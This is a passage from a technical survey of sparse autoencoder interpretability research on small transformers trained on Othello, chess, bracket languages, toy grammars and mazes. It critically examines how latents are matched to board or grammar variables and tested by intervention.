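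Bal also applied the method to a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 hand-written concepts. GPT-2 has no planted directions, so the reference for each concept was the difference between average activations on eight prompts that contained it and eight that did not. Only seven concepts had a latent whose cosine with the reference exceeded a lowered threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven latents never fired on its concept. One in seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to more than half. A single latent was the nearest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, and Bal does not explain why.

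## Othello and chess models: looking for the board in the latents

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board, with black moving first. Each move must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player who cannot do this loses the turn. The game starts with four discs on the central squares, so a full game has 60 moves.

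Most SAE experiments on board games use the two eight-layer models that Karvonen and colleagues studied, or close copies of them. The Othello model reads a game as a list of moves, with one token for each square played. The list shows which squares are occupied but not which discs have changed colour, so the model must compute the colours to represent them. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that a linear probe on the later layers classifies 99.4% of squares correctly in games it has not seen. The chess model reads games one character at a time in Portable Game Notation (PGN), for example "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and probes recover its board state almost as accurately.

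Being able to read the board from a model does not prove that the model's predictions depend on it. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that an Othello model trained on championship games predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

The first researchers to study the Othello model labelled each square black, white or empty, and needed a nonlinear probe to read the board. Later researchers found that a linear probe works if each disc is labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model predicts both players' moves, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both when discs are labelled "mine" and "theirs". Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared the two labelling schemes in a smaller model trained on a 6 by 6 board. The best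 linear probe reached 98.0% accuracy with player-relative labels and 75.5% with colour labels.

Labelling discs by colour can make a perfect latent look worthless. Suppose a latent fires whenever the disc on D4, a central square that always holds a disc, belongs to the player to move. Suppose we test it against colour labels on 1,000 positions, where each player is to move in half of them and each colour is on D4 in half of them.

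| Player to move | Disc on D4 | Positions | Latent fires | "Black on D4" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 250 | Yes | True |
| Black | White | 250 | No | False |
| White | Black | 250 | No | True |
| White | White | 250 | Yes | False |

As a detector of "black on D4", the latent has precision, recall and F1 of 0.5, and its covariance with that label is $0.25 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0$. The correlation is 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so pooling the turns cancels it out.

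The result does not depend on the even split between colours. Suppose the square holds the mover's disc with probability $m$ and the opponent's with probability $t$, whichever colour is to move. The covariance between "mine" and "black" is then

$$\frac{m}{2}\,(1 - m - t)$$

which is zero for any square that is always full. If the square is empty half the time and $m = t = 0.25$, the correlation is 0.33. All of that comes from the fact that both properties require a disc on the square, and it vanishes if the researcher leaves out the positions where the square is empty.

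Linear probes do badly with colour labels for the same reason. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "theirs" and white is to move, and no weighted sum of whose disc it is and whose turn it is separates black from white. Empty squares have the same label in both schemes. Someone searching with colour labels could therefore find latents for empty squares, miss every latent for a disc, and wrongly conclude that the SAE had failed.

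Forfeited turns can cause a subtler version of the error. The game records that Cao and colleagues use do not mark forfeits, so the same colour moves twice in a row. A program that worked out the player from the move number would then swap "mine" and "theirs" on every square until the next forfeit. Cao and colleagues avoid this by replaying each game.

Player-relative coding also predicts which inputs should share latents. If every disc changes colour and the other player is to move, the "mine" and "theirs" squares and the legal moves stay the same. Latents that track the player-relative board should therefore be invariant (unchanged) under this swap. Exact pairs of such positions are hard to find in real games. Every move adds one disc, so two positions with the same number of discs but different players to move can only arise if one game has had an odd number of forfeits and the other an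 even number. The two games also consist of different moves, so latents that record past moves need not match. Within a single game, each move switches the discs that keep their colour between "mine" and "theirs", while the discs it flips are "theirs" both before and after.

In chess, the swap must also flip the board vertically, because the two sides start at opposite ends. Karvonen and colleagues show a latent that fires strongly for a knight on e2 when Black is to move and for a knight on e7 when White is to move. They suggest that in both cases it represents an opponent's knight on the e-file, one square from the opponent's back rank. The evidence is a few games in which the latent was highly active. A search for "knight on e7" over both players' turns would count the e2 cases as false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by scoring chess latents only at the full stop before White's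 move, where "mine" always means white.

### A search for one latent per square

An experiment in early 2024 tested whether an SAE finds the same board variables as linear probes. The experimenter trained a new Othello model of the usual size on 640,000 games, then trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on its residual stream after layer 6. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, the mover's or the opponent's, which makes 192 square states. Linear probes detected 180 of these with an AUROC above 0.9, all but the 12 for the central squares. The experimenter applied the same AUROC threshold to the latents.

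Only nine latents passed, and all nine detected whether a square was empty. The best latent for detecting a disc's owner had an AUROC of 0.86, on a corner square, where discs never flip. The best AUROC on any other square was 0.83. The labels were player-relative, so the labelling error cannot explain the result. Emptiness is the easiest of the three states to compute, since it depends only on whether a square has appeared in the list of moves.

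One objection was that the model was weak, but this is unlikely to explain most of the shortfall. The model chose illegal moves 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original Othello model, and the probes misread 10% of squares. An SAE can't find a board that the model doesn't track. However, another group had trained SAEs on the original model at the same layer, with several dictionary sizes and penalties, and reported very similar results.

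Other critics blamed the L1 penalty. Even if the model represents property A, an SAE may learn one latent for "A and B" and another for "A without B", as in the toy experiments with shapes and colours. One latent did seem to detect a whole pattern, firing when the five squares from F2 to F6 were all white, and more weakly when E2 to E6 were. If these critics are right, several latents together should identify a square's state even if no single one does, which can be tested.

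A third objection was that single squares may not be the natural units. The model is trained to predict legal moves, and by layer 6 it may have turned much of the board into information about moves. The experimenter tried earlier layers and an SAE with separate encoder and decoder weights, which together raised the count from nine to 33. Most of the gain came from the choice of layer, since moving to layer 3 was enough to raise the count to as many as 30. Later accounts therefore often cite 33 of 180.

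The experimenter agreed that an SAE can find other units, but found this concerning. The probes show that the model contains a human-readable description of the board, and an SAE can learn many interpretable latents without recovering it. This matters if a researcher needs to find one particular variable.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues use two scores that separate these possibilities. Coverage looks for one latent per property, while board reconstruction allows many latents to contribute to each property. If $G$ is the set of board properties and $\phi_{i,t}$ is latent $i$ counted as on above a fraction $t$ of its maximum, then

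$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{t}\, \max_{i}\, F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

This is the best F1 that any single latent achieves for each property, averaged over all properties. Cao and colleagues use one threshold for all properties, which can lower the score but not raise it.

To measure board reconstruction, Karvonen and colleagues use one set of games to list the properties that each latent predicts with a precision of at least 0.95. A latent for "white pawn on e4 and white knight on f3" has both piece placements on its list. In a separate set of games, they mark a property as present whenever any latent with that property on its list fires. They then compute the F1 score between the marked board and the true one, ignoring empty squares, and average over boards.

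A latent can miss most cases of a property and still help with reconstruction, but false alarms add up across latents. Suppose ten latents all fire on the same 95 positions with a knight on f3, and each also fires on five positions without one, with no false alarms shared between latents. Each latent has a precision of 0.95, but together they mark a knight in 145 positions and are right in 95, a precision of 0.66.

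Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game. These are the SAEs' best scores for pieces and discs on squares, along with the scores for linear probes and for SAEs trained on a model with random weights.

| Game and score | SAE on random model | SAE on trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
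| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The high reconstruction scores support the prediction about combinations. Much of the board can be recovered from precise latents, even though the best single latent for a typical property is mediocre. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this gap to latents that detect configurations of several pieces.

However, part of the gap may come from how the two metrics average. Coverage weights every property equally, so a white king on h8 counts as much as a white pawn on e4. Reconstruction averages over boards, so common placements dominate. An SAE with good latents for common placements and poor ones for rare placements would score well on reconstruction and badly on coverage, even if it had no configuration latents. The best coverage and the best reconstruction may also come from different SAEs.

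The Othello coverage of 0.52 probably understates the match. Cao and colleagues, who ran the same evaluation suite, found that the suite skips the 64 properties for empty squares but still divides by all 192, so the highest possible score is 128/192, or 0.67. If the published figure uses this divisor, the average best F1 for the discs is 0.78, compared with 0.41 for the random model. The chess scores are also uncertain, because a second table in Karvonen and colleagues' paper gives different scores for the best SAE on the same set of chess properties (a reconstruction of 0.67 and a coverage of 0.41), and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

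SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on the usual measures, which were sparsity and how well the model predicted moves from their reconstructions, but the larger ones scored higher on coverage and board reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues also tested *p*-annealing, which starts with the L1 penalty and gradually replaces it with one closer to a count of active latents. SAEs trained this way had better coverage than standard ones and performed about as well as Gated SAEs, which use separate steps to decide whether a latent fires and how strongly.

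The chess experiments also covered properties of the whole position, such as forks, pins and *en passant*. A fork is an attack on several major pieces at once. A pin stops a piece from moving because the move would expose the king. *En passant* is a pawn capture that is possible only right after an opposing pawn advances two squares.

| Property | Linear probe | SAE reconstruction | SAE coverage | SAE coverage, random model |
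|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mover is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Mover can capture *en passant* | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Mover has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Mover can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Mover has a fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

For "can give check", coverage is higher than reconstruction because a single latent reaches an F1 of 0.54, while few latents are precise enough to contribute to reconstruction. But the random model reaches 0.52, so this latent is hardly evidence that the SAE found the property. The probes also do badly on forks and pins. The model may represent these nonlinearly or not at all, in which case a low score is weak evidence that the SAE failed. *En passant* is the most convincing result, because the capture is rare, the random model scores almost nothing and a single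 latent reaches 0.90.

### When the notation gives the answer away

A latent can match the board even when the model does not represent the board. Early in a chess game, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so a token's position in the text is enough to guess much of the board. Karvonen and colleagues measured this effect with an SAE on the first layer, where probes find very little information about the board. Its reconstruction score was 0.52 when they counted pieces on their starting squares and 0.01 when they did not. They exclude those pieces from all their chess scores.

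The perfect score for check may have a similar cause, because PGN marks a checking move with a plus sign, as in "Nd4+". In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg examined 30 latents that scored as perfect classifiers of check on Karvonen and colleagues' metrics. They warn that their five-day project may contain bugs.

They first tested whether the latents affect the model's output. Setting all 30 to 0.3 times their maximum activation made the model much more likely to predict "K", the character that begins a king move, whether or not the king was in check. It also raised the scores of characters that are invalid at that point in the notation. Almost half of the SAE's latents fire mainly at one part of the notation, such as after a full stop or after the "x" that marks a capture. The researchers suggest that the invalid characters scored higher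 because the intervention activated check latents tied to other parts of the notation.

They then deleted the plus sign and left the move unchanged. The king was still in check, but the 30 latents almost never fired. The model's probability of choosing a legal move fell from about 100% to 60%, which Kutasov and Steinberg consider higher than a model without information about the check would achieve. The model can also detect that a move gives check, since it predicts the plus sign about 97% of the time. It therefore seems to have some information about check that these latents do not carry, even though they predict check and influence king moves. "A plus sign followed the last move" describes the latents better than "the king is under attack".

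Comparison with a random model would not have exposed this problem, because the researchers score the latents at the full stop, several characters after the plus sign, and a model with random weights has not learned to carry information about the plus sign forward. The random model's low coverage for check (0.13) therefore rules out a trivial match but does not show that the trained model's latents reflect the board.

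Some of the 30 latents respond only to particular kinds of check. One responds to attacks by a knight, and two others to a rook or queen attacking from above the king. Many fire only during check but miss most checks, so they have perfect precision but low recall.

### How the matches change with depth

Two later studies compared layers. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, trained SAEs on all eight layers of an Othello model and mapped which squares the best latents detected, using ten random seeds. In the first layer, the detected squares were mostly corners and edges. In layers 2 and 4, more of them were in the centre, where discs flip often.

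Du and colleagues conclude that SAEs reveal more distinct structure than linear probes, which mostly became more accurate with depth. But the comparison is uneven, because their SAE maps count latents with an AUROC above 0.7, while their probe maps count neurons whose weights point in a similar direction to the probe. Square-by-square maps can also reflect imbalances in the data. Cao and colleagues found that in a public file of random games, one of the four possible opening moves begins only 10.8% of the games instead of the 25% that symmetry requires.

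Du and colleagues also looked for latents that track whether a disc is stable, meaning that it can never flip again. Matches with an AUROC above 0.8 were most common in layers 2 to 4. The highest scores in layer 2, 0.950 and 0.948, were for two corners. A disc in a corner is always stable, so for those squares "stable" is the same variable as "occupied". One of the two latents also scored well for six other squares, including five consecutive squares running down from its corner. They acknowledge that the latents may detect corner and edge patterns instead of stability. The results also varied between the two seeds they tested, and they did not run interventions.

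Their formula for stability also has an error, because it labels any edge disc next to a stable disc as stable, even when the two discs are different colours. If black holds the corner a1 and white holds b1, black can still flip b1 by playing on c1. A latent that tracked true stability perfectly would therefore lose points on discs like b1.

In a thesis, Zhang worked in the opposite direction, starting from each latent and looking for a rule that predicts when it fires. The model has six layers and a 128-dimensional stream, and its highest-ranked moves are legal 99.62% of the time. Each SAE has 8,192 latents, many of which never fire. Zhang trained the SAEs to preserve the model's move predictions instead of minimising the error in rebuilding the vector. Zhang then used decision trees, with up to ten yes/no tests in sequence, to predict each latent from about 700 properties of the game. Under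 this method, a latent for a combination of discs counts as a success, although it would score low on coverage.

Zhang also trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but compute an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding a single vector.

| Layer | SAE latents analysed | SAE latents with F1 above 0.99 | As a share | SAE share above 0.90 | Transcoder share above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
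| 0 | 617 | 221 | 35.8% | 50% | 58.1% |
| 1 | 714 | 201 | 28.2% | 61% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 663 | 137 | 20.7% | 64% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 351 | 54 | 15.4% | 64% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 460 | 47 | 10.2% | 59% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 4,108 | 280 | 6.8% | 43% | 1.8% |

Zhang takes the falling shares to mean that early layers hold simple facts and later ones complex representations. The pattern depends on the threshold. At 0.90, the SAE share rises until layer 2, stays about level in layer 3 and then falls. The last layer also has the most latents above 0.99, but they are a small share because it has many more active latents in total.

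The scores may also overstate how accurate the rules are. Zhang sampled equal numbers of inputs where a latent fired and where it didn't. Suppose a rule correctly predicts every firing but also predicts firing on 1% of the inputs where the latent doesn't fire. If the test sample is balanced too, the rule's F1 is 0.995. But if the latent fires on 1% of inputs in ordinary games, about half of the firings the rule predicts are wrong, and its F1 is 0.67.

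Many of the best matches are simple. Zhang's examples of SAE latents with an F1 of 1.000 include those for "square 8 has not been played" in layer 0, "square 16 has not been played" in layer 2 and "square 27 has not been played" in layer 3. These latents match the same kind of variable as the nine empty-square latents from 2024. Zhang also found a layer 4 transcoder latent for "square 8 holds the opponent's disc", with an F1 of 0.959, which is consistent with the player-relative probes.

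#### Interventions in a single game

Zhang ran six interventions, two on SAEs and four on transcoders. In layer 2, zeroing the SAE latent for "square 16 has not been played" reduced the probability of playing there by more than 90% at each of the 14 steps where that move was legal. In layer 4, Zhang zeroed ten SAE latents whose rules referred to an opponent's disc on square 20. The total probability of four moves that would be legal only without that disc rose from 20.0% to 34.1%, compared with 20.4% when an unrelated latent was zeroed. The starting value is surprisingly high, since all four moves were illegal.

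The clearest result came from the first transcoder layer. Zhang swapped the activations of two latents, one for "the current move is 32" and one for "the current move is 18". The probability of the two moves legal only after move 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the one move legal only after move 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%.

Another experiment shows that a latent's close match to a board feature does not establish that it affects the model's moves. Setting nine transcoder latents for an opponent's disc on square 8 to zero in layer 4 raised the probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc from 0.02% to 7.37%. The same intervention in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect. Zhang suggests that other latents may have carried the same information, or that later layers may have restored it. All six interventions use one 32-move game and latents chosen for their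 clear rules, so they cannot show what share of well-matched latents affect the model's moves.

### Comparing types of SAE

Cao and colleagues compared eight types of SAE, each with 8,192 latents, on the original Othello model. Different types usually have different numbers of active latents, which makes their scores hard to compare, so the team chose versions with between 184 and 260 active on average. The board reconstruction scores still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, which shows that SAEs with similar sparsity can have different latents.

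The main experiment tested whether SAEs make illegal moves easier to detect. Cao and colleagues replaced one move in a real game with an illegal one and measured the distance between the activation vectors at consecutive moves. After an illegal move, this distance tended to be shorter than usual for that stage of the game. A detector based on the change in distance reached an AUROC of about 0.68 on the residual stream. Several SAE types did better when the distance was measured between their latent activations instead, and the Gated SAE was best at about 0.75. Comparing one legal move with another gave about 0.5, the expected chance level.

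The step length combines all the latents, so the improvement does not identify a latent for illegal moves. The improvement also cannot be credited to the Gated design alone, because Karvonen and colleagues trained five of the SAEs on raw activations, while Cao and colleagues trained the other three on rescaled ones. A supervised linear probe separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94, so the residual stream contains much more information about legality than the step length does. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

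Recent chess research has moved towards transcoders. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes their advantage as showing features of the computation instead of static activations. *Chessformer* (2026) applies a transcoder with 8,192 latents to Maia-3, a chess model with a token for each square instead of each move, so a researcher can see which square activates a latent as well as which position does. Many latents appear to detect forks and pins, with their strongest activations on the squares involved. This is more promising than the low fork and pin scores of the earlier chess SAEs, but the evidence comes from the positions that activate each latent most strongly, which cannot show how many forks the latent misses.

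## Bracket, grammar and maze models: does a correlated latent do anything?

In Zhang's Othello model, removing the latents for one square at one layer changed the model's moves, but removing them at two other layers had almost no effect. Small transformers trained on brackets, grammars and mazes give more evidence on when a well-matched latent affects the output. This evidence has to come from interventions, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) also argues.

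### The intervention test

Let $x$ be the activation vector, $\hat{x}$ the SAE's reconstruction of it and $e = x - \hat{x}$ the reconstruction error. To remove latent $i$, with activation $z_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, researchers subtract its contribution:

$$x' = x - z_i d_i = (\hat{x} - z_i d_i) + e$$

The researchers set the latent to another value $c$ by adding $(c - z_i)\,d_i$ to $x$. Using the same $c$ on every input is called clamping. Scaling the latent, for example doubling it with $c = 2z_i$, is most informative when its strength encodes something, such as the order of two numbers. The researchers then run the rest of the transformer on $x'$ and compare its output with that of a normal run.

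The error $e$ stays in place because the model may use information that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Some experiments instead replace $x$ with the modified reconstruction, which discards $e$. The output can then change even if the latent is irrelevant, so the right baseline is a run on the unmodified reconstruction.

Subtracting any vector is likely to disturb the output a little, so the test also needs a control latent that is unrelated to the variable but fires about as often and as strongly. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), removing one latent with a clear interpretation increased the model's error in estimating a direction by 0.034 degrees. Removing unrelated latents with matched firing rates increased it by 0.024 degrees, so the 0.034-degree increase is hardly evidence of a specific effect. A different intervention changed the estimated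 direction by 56.4 degrees, so the measurement could detect a large effect.

When a latent has no more effect than its control, the simplest explanation is that the model doesn't use it, but another latent may carry the same information. Suppose a later layer responds fully whenever $z_1 + z_2$ is at least 1, and both latents have an activation of 1. Removing either latent leaves a sum of 1 and the output unchanged, while removing both switches the response off. A researcher who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Later layers may also recompute the missing information from other tokens.

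The intervention may also be too weak. Removing a latent that covers a tenth of the cases of a variable can affect only those cases, and removing one of the silent latents that Bal found changes nothing. Clamping a latent to its highest observed value is a stronger test, but it can create activations that never occur in normal use. The latent may also affect an output that nobody measured. The neutrino model has separate output stages, called heads, and a latent that has no effect on one head may affect another.

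### Latents for brackets, expressions and parts of speech

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained a separate transformer on each of three artificial languages. Each model has two layers and a 128-dimensional residual stream, and more than 99% of the strings it generates are valid.

The simplest language, Dyck-2, consists of correctly matched brackets of two types. Its main task variable is depth, the number of brackets still open. The second language, Expr, consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator written before its arguments. Operators take one, two or three arguments, and each argument is a digit or another expression. A program can check an expression with a single counter that tracks how many expressions are still needed. The counter starts at 1, falls by 1 at each digit, and rises by $n - 1$ at an operator with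 $n$ arguments. For "plus 3 negate 4", the counter goes from 1 to 2, 1, 1 and 0, when the expression is complete.

The third language is a small fragment of English with ten words for each of six parts of speech. An adjective must be followed by a noun, and a verb can be followed by anything except another verb.

Menon and colleagues trained SAEs on the output of the first layer, with dictionaries of 128 to 1,024 latents. They inspected the latents by hand, proposed a property for each promising one, and calculated the correlation between each property and its latent's activation.

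| Language | Property | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Expr | Exactly one more expression needed | 0.972 |
| Expr | Last token of the sequence | 0.984 |
| English | Adverb | 0.999 |
| English | Adjective | 0.985 |
| English | Verb | 0.964 |
| English | Conjunction | 0.932 |
| Dyck-2 | No open bracket of the first type | 0.925 |
| Dyck-2 | Depth of 11 or more | 0.924 |
| Dyck-2 | No open bracket of the second type | 0.814 |

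These correlations are good evidence that the latents predict their variables. They also limit how much a latent can respond to anything else, because the squared correlation is the share of the latent's variance that a linear function of the property explains. That share is 99.8% for the adverb latent but only 66% for the last bracket latent in the table. The remaining third may come from another property or just from uneven firing strength.

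Another bracket latent has a correlation of 0.912 with a much stranger property, which holds for all brackets at depth 0, plus the first opening bracket and all closing brackets at depth 1. Menon and colleagues chose this description after inspecting the latent's activations, so the correlation measures how well they summarised the latent more than whether the latent matches a natural variable of the language. A different latent takes one of a few values at each opening bracket, and that value determines its value at the matching closing bracket.

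#### Sensitivity to training settings

Menon and colleagues measured how much an SAE's settings matter by replacing the first layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction and counting how many generated strings were still valid. They compared TopK SAEs with L1 SAEs and tried four ways of normalising vectors (rescaling them to a standard size). The figures are averages over dictionary sizes and sparsity settings.

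| Normalisation | Dyck-2, L1 | Dyck-2, TopK | Expr, L1 | Expr, TopK | English, L1 | English, TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 49.3% | 33.3% | 99.9% | 0.3% | 92.5% |
| Input and decoder, with a learned offset | 0% | 3.5% | 6.5% | 69.1% | 1.1% | 50.1% |
| Input only | 0.01% | 50.0% | 0.06% | 99.8% | 0.01% | 80.8% |
| Input and reconstruction | 0% | 0.06% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.4% |

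TopK SAEs usually did much better than L1 SAEs, but changing the normalisation could turn a nearly perfect TopK SAE for Expr into a useless one. If we can't find a latent for a variable, the cause may therefore be the SAE's settings rather than the transformer. Menon and colleagues say that L1 SAEs consistently failed to yield interpretable latents, although their latent for the last token of an expression came from an L1 SAE.

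### Clamping the latents

If the latent for "exactly one more expression needed" controls the counter, clamping it to its maximum should make the model finish after one more expression, even when more are needed. Menon and colleagues report results for four incomplete expressions, which needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more. They clamped the latent to its maximum, to zero and, in case its effect ran in the opposite direction, to minus its maximum. The model generated exactly the required number of expressions every time.

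For English, they clamped the adjective latent at every token while the model generated text, using eleven values between minus and plus its maximum. Neither the mix of parts of speech nor the share of grammatical sentences visibly changed. Latents for other parts of speech gave similar results.

Menon and colleagues conclude that the latents are only correlational. Clamping these latents one at a time had little effect, and the use of maximum clamping makes it less likely that the intervention was just too weak to have one. But the information in them may be redundant. In Expr, the model must track something equivalent to the counter to finish expressions correctly. It still did so with the latent clamped, so it must get this information from other latents or from the earlier tokens, which the second layer's attention can read. In English, each word belongs to one part of speech, so any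 latents that identify individual words also carry the information in the adjective latent.

Redundancy is more likely for the part-of-speech latents because their SAE allows 128 of its 1,024 latents to be active at once. The stream has only 128 dimensions, so 128 active latents can reconstruct any vector exactly if their directions are independent and the coefficients have the right signs. Training therefore puts little pressure on the SAE to represent all the information about a variable in one latent.

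The experiments also replace the whole activation with its reconstruction, and Menon and colleagues report no control latents. Neither weakness matters much here, because the Expr model still completed its expressions correctly and a control is mainly needed to interpret a change. The narrow coverage of the interventions is a more serious limit. Menon and colleagues write that most latents have no causal effect, but they report intervening only on the counter and part-of-speech latents, and not at all in the bracket model.

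### Training an SAE to find latents with effects

Menon and colleagues argue that SAE training should encourage causal latents directly. They added a term to the loss that compares two tokens from the same sequence. Let $l_1$ and $l_2$ be the tokens' lists of latent activations, and let $g$ be the rest of the computation, from the SAE's decoder to the model's scores for the next token. The second token is the one whose activations are closest to those of the first. For a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the added term is

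$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}} = d\big(g(\lambda l_1 + (1-\lambda) l_2),\ \lambda g(l_1) + (1-\lambda) g(l_2)\big)$$

where $d$ is the mean squared error. The term is small when mixing two tokens' latents has the same effect as mixing their outputs in the same proportions.

With this term, the SAEs had latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs whose effects followed the grammar. Raising an adjective latent produced more nouns, and raising a verb latent produced fewer verbs. There is therefore evidence that these latents both predict parts of speech and affect the output. However, clamping a latent shows only that the model responds to that direction, which is a weaker finding than that the model normally depends on it.

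The share of grammatical sentences fell sharply as soon as the mix of words shifted. Menon and colleagues relate this to the difficulty of separating correlated properties, but it may have a simpler explanation. Clamping a true adjective latent at every token would lead the model to predict a noun after each word, including after other nouns, which this grammar never allows. A successful intervention should therefore reduce the share of grammatical sentences.

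The new term is zero if $g$ is linear, because both sides of the comparison are then equal, and it is also zero for a latent that has no effect, so it does not reward causal effects as such. Menon and colleagues recognise that the term favours latents with nearly linear effects, and they use this to explain its main limitation, which is that the SAEs had no latents for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions. The possible next words after an adjective, verb or adverb don't depend on the rest of the sentence, but after a noun they depend on whether the noun is a subject or an object. The model has to work that out with attention, a highly nonlinear operation. With the added term, Menon and colleagues also found no interpretable latents in the bracket and expression models, which depend on attention too.

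They tested this explanation by clamping an adjective latent to its maximum and passing on only part of the resulting change. They compared predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Passing on only the change in the second layer's MLP output gave almost the same predictions as the full intervention (a divergence of 0.0065). Passing on only the change in that layer's attention output barely changed the predictions from the normal run (a divergence of 0.00009).

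It is less clear how the change then reaches the MLP, which reads both the stream and the attention output. In the published figures, changing only the attention part of the MLP's input nearly reproduced the full effect (0.04), and changing only the stream part did not (1.53). The explanation predicts the opposite, that the change reaches the MLP directly through the stream. Either the two rows are swapped or attention matters more than the explanation allows.

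### Mazes: latents that redraw the map

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) obtained clearer effects in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. Their mazes are grids in which only some neighbouring cells are connected, without loops, so there is at most one route between any two cells. The input lists the connections in random order, separated by semicolons, and then gives the start and target cells. The transformer outputs the path one cell at a time.

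The two maze models, nicknamed Stan and Terry, each have six layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Stan solves 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%. They differ mainly in how they encode a token's position. Stan learns a separate vector for each position in the input, while Terry uses rotary embeddings, which encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention calculation.

Spies and colleagues trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on the stream after the first layer. They initially compared latents in mazes with and without a given connection, but adding a connection can also change the path, which activates other latents. So they looked only at the semicolon right after each connection, where the model has read the connection but not yet started on the path. For each connection, they trained a decision tree to predict its presence from the latents, using 10,000 examples, half with the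 connection and half without. The trees showed which latents carried the information.

In Terry, each connection had a single latent that identified it almost perfectly. In Stan, the trees needed two latents for each connection, one specific to that connection and another, number 1422, that was involved in all of them. A second SAE trained on Stan showed the same pattern. Scoring Stan's latents one at a time could therefore understate how well the SAE represents the connections, even though two latents are enough to identify each one.

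#### Comparing the latents with attention

Attention patterns can also be used to find the connections, without relying on the SAE. At each semicolon, three of Stan's eight attention heads in the first layer and all four of Terry's attend to the two cells just named. (A head is one of several parallel units that copy information between tokens.) In Stan, one head mainly handles alternate cells of the grid, like the white squares of a chessboard, and two others handle the rest.

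Spies and colleagues calculated what Stan's heads write into the stream for each connection and compared it with the SAE's decoder directions. The two agreed closely once the connection latent was combined with −0.6 times the general latent. The team chose that coefficient to maximise the agreement, so part of the match is due to fitting, but fitting can explain only a little of it because all connections share the same coefficient.

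They also intervened on the heads, replacing a head's output at a connection's semicolon with its average over 500 examples without that connection. This changed the connection's latents, and in Stan the heads that mattered for each latent followed the same chessboard pattern. The result shows how the model produces the information in the latents, but not whether later layers use it. In Terry, the heads also affected the latents, but without a clear division of labour.

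#### Adding and removing connections

To test whether the model used a connection's latent, Spies and colleagues changed the latent and checked whether the model's path fitted the altered maze. They ran 200 examples for each connection and counted only mazes that the model had originally solved. In one example, they activated Terry's latent 250 to add a connection between cells (1,2) and (1,3), and the model's path went through an opening that did not exist in its input.

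These interventions used the SAE's reconstruction, but reconstruction alone did not change the models' behavior. A control latent is also less necessary than in the grammar experiments, because random damage would rarely produce a correct path through one particular altered maze. The Terry results therefore support all three claims about a latent: it predicts its variable, it is almost always exactly zero at other connections' semicolons, and changing it redirects the path. However, the evidence for exclusivity is limited to semicolons.

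Adding a connection worked more often than removing one. Spies and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. But two differences between the interventions would make removal less effective even if the model relied equally on both. An added connection has no semicolon of its own, so Spies and colleagues switched its latent on at every semicolon, and a maze that connects all the cells of a 5 by 5 grid has at least 24. Removing a connection usually changes only one vector, because its latent is usually nonzero at only one semicolon. The names of the removed connection's two cells also remain in the input, where later layers can still use them.

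Setting a latent to the highest value seen for it in a small sample usually worked better than setting every latent to 10. A researcher who tried only 10 could wrongly conclude that the model does not use a latent, when the value was just badly chosen.

Stan's results show how the test itself can produce a null result. Adding connections worked in 35% of cases, but every removal failed. To test removal, Spies and colleagues had to start with a maze containing one extra connection, which made the input longer than those in Stan's training. Stan cannot handle such inputs and failed on these mazes before they changed any latents, so the failed removals don't show whether it needs its connection latents. When they instead added a connection through the latents, the input stayed the same length and Stan could sometimes use the added connection.

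### Removing latents for single words

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the error-preserving version of the test to much larger language models. It studied latents that respond to one token and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". As with the part-of-speech latents, a program can check the variable exactly. For the causal tests, the paper selected latents whose decoder direction was close to the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input.

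They removed each latent wherever it was active and measured the change in the token's logit, the model's score for it as the next token. They compared each latent with five controls from the same SAE that had similar activation strengths. They tested every layer in five of the models, using GemmaScope, LlamaScope and community-trained BatchTopK SAEs.

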